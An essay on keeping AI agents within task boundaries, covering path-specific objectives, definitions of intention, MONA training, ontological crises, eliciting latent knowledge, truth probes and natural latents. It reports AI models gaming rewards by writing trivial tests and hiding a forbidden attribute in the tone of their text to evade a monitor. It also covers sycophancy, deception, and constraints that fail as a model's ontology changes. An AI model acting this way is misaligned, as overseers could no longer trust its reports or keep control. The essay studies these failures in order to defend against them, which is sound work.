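An agent that is indifferent to something will not protect it, so removing the motive to exploit a reader's tastes also removes the motive to avoid ruining them. Suppose the website adds article C, which gets 0.7 clicks now but leaves the reader so bitter that later articles get only 0.3. The real total is 1.0, the lowest of the three, and an ordinary click-maximising agent would avoid C. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates later clicks using the reader's default tastes. It counts 0.6 later clicks for C, for a total of 1.3, and therefore shows it.

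The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are *stable*, that is, if actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since these already withstand influence from many directions, but they also raise the possibility that the articles a user finds most interesting are the ones that would radicalise that user. Although a single example can show that a system is unstable, nobody has a general way to prove that one is stable.

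In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman think the agent may go further and act just as if it were manipulating the variable. They imagine an agent that picks opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns more when they buy expensive items. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashier and costs more. A new player who loses to someone with the flashy sword will overrate it and buy it. The designers therefore score the agent on what the new player would buy if their ranking of the swords had not changed.

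This works if the choice of opponent affects only the ranking. But the newcomer also learns about the game from the match, and what they learn can affect purchases too. If the lessons that make players spend more tend to come with an inflated opinion of the flashy sword, the agent will choose matches that produce both. The team that defined control incentives accepted in a reply that a variable can be affected in this way without a control incentive. They had already added "instrumental" to the concept's name to separate control as a means from control as a side effect.

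The score is also hard to estimate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that for effects beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure the quantity needed. Suppose article A makes a reader more loyal, and loyalty affects both later clicks and later tastes. The path-specific score measures how often a reader would click if they were as loyal as A would make them but had the tastes of someone who never saw A. No such reader exists, so designers have to approximate the score unless they have a simulator that can compute it. A bad approximation may lead the agent to choose the wrong article, but it does not restore the incentive to change tastes, as long as the estimate of the default tastes does not depend on the agent's choice.

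Approximations can also make the agent perform worse. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting clicks with a model trained by offering each post individually, so that earlier posts can't influence the reader. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post warned that this would leave much less training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

Finally, the designers have to list the delicate variables. If they leave out the weather, the painting robot has a motive to keep rain away from wet paint, and this motive becomes more dangerous as the robot gets better at controlling storms. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe the choice of what to protect as a complicated ethical decision. It is also unclear how to divide a real situation into variables, and some obvious candidates for protection, such as people's beliefs, are hard to observe.

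### What counts as intending an effect

People draw a similar line when they excuse harm that someone caused unintentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention using causal models. Roughly, an agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good once that variable was fixed at the value the agent's action would give it. If several variables must be fixed to make the alternative as good, the agent intends to affect all of them, provided each one is needed.

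By this definition, the ordinary website agent intends to change the reader's tastes, because if the tastes were going to change anyway, B would earn 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 clicks, more than A's 1.4. The agent with the path-specific objective does not intend to embitter the reader with article C, because if the reader were going to be bitter anyway, C would still score 1.3 and B 1.2, and the agent would still choose C.

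Whether someone intends a result depends on the alternatives to their action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

What an agent intends also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits and kills a man, and the collision stops it before it reaches five others. The person intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends the death too if one variable stands for both. The same problem arises when a designer uses intention as a boundary. An agent that seizes a factory might intend "the agent controls the factory" but not "the owner has lost it"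 if the model treats them as separate variables and only the first affects the score.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's further definition of intending a particular outcome. For example, a video app might score whenever the user keeps watching, and its best possible outcome might be that the user falls asleep with the app running. The definition implies that the app intends this outcome, even though the app cannot cause it. It also implies that the app does not intend the ordinary watching that it does cause, because this is not the best possible outcome.

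Ward and colleagues instead say that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome, again with no unnecessary outcomes included. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

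There is a proof that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the causal diagram runs from its decision through that outcome to its score. The same test applies to control incentives, so a redesign that breaks every such chain removes both the intention and the control incentive.

But Bob knew that he would destroy Alice's car, and the law would not necessarily excuse him. Legal scholars distinguish direct intent from indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what somebody directly intends. For example, someone who bombs an insured plane to collect the payout indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent. The moral doctrine of double effect is also stricter, because it permits an action with bad side effects only if the good effects outweigh them. A path-specific objective does not weigh effects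 on delicate variables in this way.

### Looking for intentions in behaviour

Designers may not know what a trained agent is aiming at. Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. They tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was intended to get the user medical help.

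Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more innocent explanation is that it did not identify what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. The added sentence was supposed to fix one outcome, but it may also have changed the information available to the model or which goal it prioritised.

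*Instrumental Choices* (2026) uses a related comparison to test language-model agents. Each agent works in a simulated workspace where policy documents set out the official procedure, while logs, notes and schedules reveal a tempting shortcut. The prompt contains no instruction to take it. In two variants of a task, the agent has permission to take the same action, but the action helps it in only one. If agents take the action more often in that variant, its usefulness probably explains the difference, since they have permission in both.

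### Removing incentives while training language models

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, normally gives each action credit for everything that follows. A model can therefore learn to use an early action to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive without a list of delicate variables. Their method, whose name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", changes what each action earns:

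ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

In MONA, the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An agent trained in this way provably has no control incentive over later states or later rewards. BoMAI is similarly indifferent to everything after the current episode, while MONA applies this indifference to each step and relies on the overseer for foresight.

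One experiment with MONA used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward for each test the program passed. Its reward for writing the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

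In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, where the monitor didn't detect it. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

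The approval has to be a forecast. When the researchers based it on what happened after a frozen model finished the loan task, the model in training learned to pass nationality to the frozen one, again through tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how the protection weakens as approval depends more on real outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA does not stop a model from gaining reward through a single bad action, such as writing a program that hard-codes the answers the tests expect. The model also keeps an incentive to mislead the overseer about the consequences of its action. It is unlikely to learn brilliant strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good. For this reason, and because the risks seemed limited at the time, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They also warn that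 MONA removes only the incentive that comes from the reward. A model may have picked up other aims elsewhere in training, and it could still carry out a harmful multi-step plan to pursue them.

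## How the boundary depends on the agent's ontology

Each proposal so far relies on a list of named things. Armstrong and Levinstein list air pressures and share prices, and a path-specific objective needs a list of delicate variables. The agent has to find these things in its world model, but it may describe the world in different terms, or change its terms as it learns. A model's ontology is the kinds of things and variables it contains. A boundary that works in one ontology can fail in another, even if the rule stays the same.

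### One rule in three models

Programmers might give a furniture-painting robot the rule "move nothing outside the room" and write it as a check. Before acting, the robot goes through the things outside the room and confirms that each will be where it would have been if the robot had stayed idle.

At first the robot's model consists of objects such as chairs, walls and parked cars, and the check works. It accepts a plan to paint a chair and rejects a plan to push a car down the street.

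Then the robot learns that objects consist of atoms, and rebuilds its model out of atoms alone. The new model has no entries of the type "object", so the rule no longer refers to anything, and the list of things to check is empty. In logic, and in most programming languages, any claim about every item on an empty list is true. The check that every object has stayed put therefore succeeds, and the plan to push the car passes.

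If the programmers instead apply the rule to the model's basic ingredients, such as atoms, no plan passes, because every movement of the robot very slightly shifts every atom outside, as with the tin of paint. It is also unclear which atoms are outside, since air drifts under the door and the surface of the wall slowly wears away.

In quantum field theory, the basic ingredients are fields that fill all of space, and particles are disturbances in those fields. The fields themselves never go anywhere, so on a literal reading nothing moves. If any change in a field counts as movement instead, everything the robot does breaks the rule.

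| Robot's model | What "thing" refers to | Plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | chairs, cars and so on | those that leave outside objects alone |
| Atoms | "objects", which the model lacks | all |
| Atoms | each atom | none |
| Quantum fields | each field, which has no position to change | all |
| Quantum fields | the state of a field at each point | none |

Under a strict prohibition, a robot with no permitted plan stops, which is inconvenient but safe. The dangerous rows are the ones where every plan passes. Under a penalty on the number of things moved, both failures are dangerous, because every plan gets the same penalty, either zero or the maximum.

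### Losing the constraint as the model improves

Tests may not reveal this problem, just as an impact penalty may work in tests and saturate only after the agent learns more physics. Yudkowsky calls this a treacherous context change. The agent looks confined while its model is simple, but the constraint fails when the model improves. By then the agent may be too intelligent to shut down.

An agent's ontology can change without a discovery in physics. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a realistic agent would use several levels of description, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would probably find a more efficient way to represent something long before it discovered what that thing was made of. A delivery robot might replace its list of parked cars with a figure for how crowded each street is, because this predicts its journey times just as well.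 Its world model would then no longer contain the objects that a rule about moving parked cars refers to.

People have mostly coped with such changes. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. This is why people can keep their values when their ideas about atoms and quarks change. Similarly, a rule about cars can survive the discovery of quarks if the agent still represents cars. Demski and Garrabrant also ask what happens to values when the high-level models themselves change radically, as they do for the delivery robot, but they have no answer.

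### Translating a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this predicament an ontological crisis. The agent's goal is defined for its old model, and the agent cannot plan until it has translated the goal into the new one. He proposes a way to translate it when both models have a finite number of states and share the same actions and possible sensor readings.

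The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. It also looks for a second map in the other direction. Good maps let either model stand in for the other. To test them on the action "step right", the agent

- predicts the result directly in the new model;
- translates its position into the old model, steps right there, and translates the result back.

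The two predictions should match as closely as possible. The same has to hold for every action, for predictions that start in the old model, and for what the sensors will show. A hill-climbing program, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch. The translated goal is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over all old states t.

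De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The map sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the translated goal is still to stand at the right end.

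A boundary is harder to translate. Suppose the agent also had orders to stay out of the left half of the corridor, which was squares 1 and 2 of the original four. De Blanc's map then gives these results:

| New square | Corresponding old square | Value of the goal | Degree to which the square is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
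| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can see the ends of the corridor, which fixes their translation. The agent can't see the edge of the forbidden half, so the middle square is about half forbidden. The corridor is symmetrical, so the extra 0.003 presumably reflects only where the search stopped.

Facts that the agent neither sees nor affects have no reliable translation. Suppose the old model records whether a sealed crate across the street holds paint or poison, and nothing in the agent's experience depends on which. A translation that swaps the two fits as well as the correct one. This is a serious weakness because the boundary is mainly needed for facts like these.

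De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hoped it would be a starting point for work on the subject. The calculation is impractical for large models, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors or time steps of a different length.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong studies the same transition without requiring two complete models of the world. He describes a model by its features, the range of situations where it is valid, and the probabilities it gives for some features when others are known. A better model usually distinguishes situations that the old one treated as identical. For example, the ideal gas law treats a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen alike, while a more accurate law does not.

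Let q be the map that forgets the new distinctions and returns the old description. A rule R* in the new model is a faithful translation of the old rule R if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new situation e that the old model covers. Many different rules can pass this test. Model splintering happens when two of them are both simple and natural, but disagree about situations the agent may now meet.

Suppose the furniture robot learned the word "outside" in a building where everything outside the room was behind a wall and belonged to someone else. "Behind a wall" and "someone else's" are then equally good translations of the word. But the company's own van in the street is outside only under the first translation, and a neighbour's toolbox left in the room is outside only under the second.

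Armstrong suggests that an agent should become more cautious, or ask people what they meant, when its goal splinters. The designers would then need only a sensible way to extend their definition of "outside" when a hard case arises, not a definition that holds in every possible universe. But Armstrong's definition of splintering depends on which translations between models count as simple and how much disagreement between them matters, and he leaves both open. Without some standard for these, every rule would splinter in every new model, because some translation will always differ on a single object, such as one particular van.

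### What the model knows and what people would say

Nobody can write out the ontology of a large neural network, so designers cannot apply either method to it directly. They could instead train the network to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Did anything outside the domain change?"

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the answers might be false even if the network has the information. Its example is a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its computations. The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that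 uses those computations to answer questions, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the AI's model and puts them in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. For the question about the task domain, they might answer as follows:

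| What changed outside | What people can see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing unusual | "No" | "No" |
| The robot knocked over a bin | the bin on its side | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A factory secretly changed hands | nothing unusual | "Yes" | "No" |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and both reporters get those right. If people mislabel any cases, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator makes the same mistakes.

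Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training produce the direct translator. One idea is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But only the translator's size depends on the AI's ontology. If simulating a person takes a million lines of code, translating might take 10,000 lines from a model made of objects and ten million from one made of quantum fields. The penalty would favour the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second, so this safeguard could also work in early tests and fail as the model improved.

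Penalising computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the AI has already done. Christiano and colleagues did not rule it out, but they could not show it would be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would find consistent with the video.

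Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy ontologies that people would not recognise as higher-level or lower-level descriptions of anything. The best model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". They find examples like the quantum fields convenient, but do not think a deep mismatch about physics is very likely.

The problem remains even if people and the AI use the same variables. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they do, and proves that even perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict,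 every agent that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator.

The first result establishes only a possibility, and it does not apply to a method that uses the agent's internals to favour honest agents. Friedl and colleagues also ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model. "Did you move a car?" may be such a question for a robot that no longer represents cars.

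### Reading beliefs from a network's activations

Many researchers now try to read a network's beliefs with probes, simple classifiers trained on its activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the language model Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones. The statements covered five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

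When the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, the same probes scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on every one, so the information was there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that had learned through rewards to deceive. A probe trained in the wrong context failed, while one trained on a mixture of contexts separated truth from falsehood perfectly.

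Both repairs required labelled examples of the difficult case. Ying and colleagues could get these examples by first asking the same question without the user's opinion. Designers have no comparable way to label changes outside the task domain that people cannot detect. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the activations along the general truth direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction to decide what is true.

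Researchers also struggle to tell whether a test model believes what they think it does. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. It then trained 13 new models and used their written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. Lie detectors, including two probes, transferred poorly to these new models.

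Behaviour gives a further check that does not require a probe. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for the probability of an event and, in a separate conversation, has it choose an action that depends on the event. If the action helps predict the truth after accounting for the stated probability, the model's choice used information that its stated probability left out. A robot would fail this test if it reported that it was not blocking a street but planned its own routes around it.

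*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared the belief inferred from many of a model's responses with a single probability the model stated. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. This suggests that capable models can report their beliefs well when asked directly, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that gains by hiding a change.

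### Where the agent ends

Anyone who draws a boundary around the task also assumes a line between the agent and the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game that he affects only through the controller and observes only through the screen, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kinds of parts, and has no well-defined inputs and outputs. Most theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei, although every real agent is in Emmy's position.

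Suppose the furniture robot's program runs on rented servers. If its world model treats the servers as part of the robot, taking over more of them is a change to itself, which a rule about the outside world doesn't forbid. If the model treats them as part of the outside world, every calculation is a side effect because it changes the state of the servers. If a second copy of the program is running elsewhere, the robot may count itself as controlling one copy or both, depending on what it includes in itself.

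*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) models agents using Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each state of the environment, and a possible world in each cell. It describes a division between agent and environment precisely, but the same worlds can fill many different tables, so somebody still has to choose the division.

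An agent that can predict its own behaviour also has trouble with the baseline. If it is certain that it will paint, the probability that it stays idle is zero, and

P(outcome | idle) = P(outcome and idle) / P(idle) = 0/0.

Armstrong and Levinstein's unreliable start signal avoids this, but a null action that the agent knows it will not take does not.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a failure in an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs of what each choice would earn it. Given enough time, the agent can prove that taking the $10 would earn it nothing, because it will take the $5, which makes the assumption that it takes the $10 false, and a false assumption implies anything. It therefore takes the $5. A low-impact agent that reasoned this way might prove that the factories would have changed hands even if it had stayed idle, and so count its takeover as no change.

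Today's agents do not plan this way. Ordinary planning software avoids the problem by treating the action as a free choice made from outside the model, like an intervention in a causal model. This works well in practice, but it puts the agent back in Alexei's position, with a boundary that its designers drew.

### Keeping the rule attached to the world

Designers could fix the agent's ontology, but de Blanc notes that such an agent is not very powerful. A robot that will only ever paint furniture can probably manage with concepts like "chair" and "wall", but the strawberry task needs new biotechnology, which probably requires new concepts.

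A fixed vocabulary can also produce strange beliefs. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. If its goal is to make diamonds, it tries to make them in the imagined universe that contains the computer. A rule against moving atoms outside the room would have the same fault, because in the agent's model the real street would be a pattern in the computer's memory, which the rule might not protect.

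Designers can instead define the boundary over observations, since the possible sensor readings stay the same when the model changes. For example, a rule might require the street cameras to show what they would have shown anyway. De Blanc finds this kind of solution unsatisfactory, because designers care about the world and the readings are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. The robot could play a recording to the cameras, and the rule would not protect streets without cameras. Even an observed number can be ambiguous, which is why BoMAI needs a bias towards benign models of its reward.

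The remaining option is to let the model change but require a fresh translation of the rule each time. This is the only one of the three that allows a powerful agent and still aims at the world itself, but it has several difficulties:

- The agent may not notice the change. Armstrong points out that an ideal learner that weighs up every possible computer program would move from classical to quantum physics by adjusting the weights, as it does after any observation. Nothing in its algorithm would mark this adjustment as special.
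- A series of good translations can hide an ambiguity. Suppose a robot learns to count red cubes in a room where everything red is a cube. It first translates the rule as "count red things" and later learns to recognise shapes. The rule still seems clear, although the original lessons never settled whether colour or shape mattered. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training, and not just with the previous model.
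- The agent could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is also a word in the old vocabulary. Arbital imagines an agent that expects programmers to consist of carbon atoms and can find only quantum fields.
- Some translations require a value judgement. Once an agent that makes diamonds learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether a heavier form of carbon counts. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which knowing all the facts about its brain would not settle.

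These replies also assume that the agent changes its model only to predict better. Naiff and Goel similarly assume that it does not tamper with the model to evade its own penalty. Translation would be much easier if some human concepts appeared in every good model of the world, and the theory of natural latents is an attempt to identify such concepts.

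## Concepts shared by humans and AI systems as anchors

A rule about cars would survive any change of ontology if every good model of the world had a place for cars. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks something like this is true of most everyday concepts. He set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own:

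1. The world has small summaries. Far from a system, in space or in time, only a little of the information about it still matters. Someone across the room from a spinning gear may need to know its speed, but not the position of each atom.
2. Many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.
3. Human concepts, such as "car" and "tree", are mostly summaries of this kind.

A task boundary requires all three conditions. If different minds learn different summaries, the agent may have no concept of a car. If most human concepts are not such summaries, the agent and its designers may share the concepts of temperature and pressure but not the concept of car ownership.

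### What chaos leaves behind

Chaos pushes some impact penalties to their maximum, but Wentworth treats it as a reason to expect small summaries. He imagines a billiard table without friction. If the balls have radius R and are a distance L apart, each collision multiplies an error in the angle of the shot by about L/2R. For balls with a radius of 3 cm and a spacing of 30 cm, the factor is 5, so after ten collisions an error of a millionth of a degree has grown to almost ten degrees. A forecaster soon cannot tell where the balls are, but one who knew their total energy at the start still knows it, because collisions do not change it.

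For a gas in a sealed container, only the energy, the volume and the number of molecules help predict the distant future, and together they fix the temperature and pressure. An agent gains almost nothing by tracking anything else over long periods, whatever its goal. This is a reason to expect very different minds to settle on the same few variables.

The argument does not establish how small the summaries are. Chaos could erase ten million facts about a gas and leave a trillion trillion others. Wentworth argues from experience that small summaries must be common, because science could not work as it does without them. What counts as a summary also depends on distance, since the gear's speed matters across the room but not in another galaxy. Some details last because something preserves them, as when organisms copy their genes or people lock up their belongings. Much of what a boundary should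 protect is preserved in this way, which the physics of billiard balls does little to explain.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model. Two agents, say a person and an AI, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what it observes with a latent, a variable Λ that it does not observe directly. A latent may satisfy either of two conditions:

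- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either part is enough to work out Λ.

A natural latent satisfies both. In Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature is then a natural latent, at least approximately, and it is easy to find variables that meet only one condition:

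| Variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | yes | yes |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 degrees | no, because the chunks also share the exact figure | yes |
| The position and speed of every molecule in the first chunk | yes | no, because the second chunk does not reveal them |

The main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. If Λ is a mediator, then X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. If Λ′ is redundant, both of these quantities equal Λ′, so they always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′.

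If the person's concept is a natural latent and the AI's latent is any mediator, then the AI's latent determines the person's concept, because that concept is redundant. This holds however strange the rest of the AI's model is.

The converse also holds. The AI could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as its latent, since each is trivially a mediator. The person's concept is guaranteed to translate in both cases only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So, among latents that mediate, translation is guaranteed if and only if the person's latent is natural.

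The theorem tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias exactly mediates between the batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. The theorem's bound is twice this figure, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

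### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The two agents assign the same probabilities to what they will observe in X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.
- They divide their observations into the same two parts.
- Each agent's latent explains all the dependence between the parts.
- A natural latent exists. The parts must be independent given some quantity on which they always agree, and many pairs of variables have no such quantity.

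The third assumption does not hold for the delivery robot that replaced its list of parked cars with a single number for crowding. Photographs from the two ends of a street would show the same red van, and the crowding number does not explain why the van appears in both. The theorem therefore does not imply that the robot's model represents the van.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner criticised the second assumption in their 2023 write-up of Wentworth's earlier results, before the 2025 theorem. They pointed out that a harmless change of variables can destroy redundancy. Suppose two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1, so that each particle's position reveals which. The same particles can also be described by their average position and the distance between them. The average is near +1 or −1, but the distance is near zero either way, so these two variables don't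 share any information.

Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division, because causes act locally and nobody has a reason to use variables that mix distant patches of space. Jenner was not convinced, because physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass.

Even an agreed division can be too fine. One roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate. The bias is therefore close to a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, but not over two single rolls.

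Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theory ignores how a mind stores its information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a message scrambled by one contains all the original information in a form nobody can use. Wentworth agreed completely and said he was working on it. The 2025 theorem does not resolve the objection, because it proves only that some function maps the AI's latent to the person's. With no limit on the function, this is a weak kind of translation, as Sutter and colleagues showed with unrestricted maps.

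Two other complaints were that the results applied only at infinite distances and that there had been no major experiments after more than three years of work. Wentworth accepted the first, and the error bounds in the 2025 paper partly address it. In response to the second, he said he had run fairly simple checks on small image-recognition networks and wanted to find the right answers quickly before building a case to convince others.

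### Crates, accounts and airspace

The theory applies well to a sealed crate. A camera on either side can show where the crate is and whether anyone has opened it, so "leave the crate where it is, and leave it shut" should translate into almost any model that explains both views. The guarantee does not cover the crate's contents, because neither camera shows them, and de Blanc's method could not translate them either.

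Convention partly determines what counts as "the client's project" or "this account." Suppose an agent is told to change only one client's website and finds a style sheet that two clients share. The file's contents don't establish which client's project it belongs to.

Conventions can leave many redundant traces, though. For example, the bank's database, the card and the monthly statements all show who owns an account. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one participant suggested that an unnatural concept becomes natural when influential people use it, because it then helps to predict events far away, and Wentworth agreed.

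But conventions can change. Another participant gave the example of American property law, which traditionally gave landowners everything above their land without limit. After airplanes arrived, the law eventually changed so that landowners could not forbid flights over their land. An agent that had perfectly learned the old concept would then have had the boundary in the wrong place. Before the change, it could not have learned the new boundary from existing deeds, because nobody had drawn it yet.

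The same participant doubted that even people share concepts as widely as the hypothesis implies. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists, who had the same kind of brain and were looking at the same sea, thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist.

Wentworth claims that natural concepts are roughly *discrete*, meaning that no two of them are arbitrarily close together. This would explain how people learn a new word from a few examples. It would also let designers point roughly at "car" and be confident that the agent had only one concept nearby. He does not claim that every mind uses every natural concept, since people who live near the equator may have no concept of snow.

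### Grue

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what makes a concept natural by inventing a deliberately unnatural one, *grue*. A thing is grue if people examine it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the two claims predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

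Banning concepts whose definitions mention a date excludes grue only if green is already part of the basic vocabulary. Goodman showed this with a companion concept, *bleen*, which covers things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with grue and bleen, "green" has to be defined with a date, as grue if examined before it and bleen otherwise.

The boundary of a task domain has the same problem. If a robot's training ends in December, the training data fit the boundary "outside the room" and equally fit "outside the room until December, and inside it from January". Fodor's fridgeons raised the same difficulty for a penalty on changes, and grue shows why a simple formal rule will not remove it.

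Natural latents only partly help. An object's colour is a natural latent over two observations of it, so a model that explains both observations must represent the difference between green and blue. But under the theorem, two latents are equivalent if each determines the other. An agent that knows the date can convert green and blue into grue and bleen, and back again, without losing information. The theorem guarantees that the agent can tell the colours apart, but not that it will apply a rule about green things in the same way next January. Goodman's own solution was to prefer concepts that people have already used in successful predictions. This relies on human history, which an AI with a new ontology may not share.

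### Membranes, fences and Markov blankets

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2022 that some boundaries are less arbitrary than others because living things maintain them. Cells have membranes, people have skin, families have fences and countries have borders. If these are natural divisions in the world, an AI could learn to respect them without first learning everything the people inside them want.

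Critch's definition builds on the Markov blanket, an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between an inside and an outside if

P(inside, outside | B) = P(inside | B) × P(outside | B).

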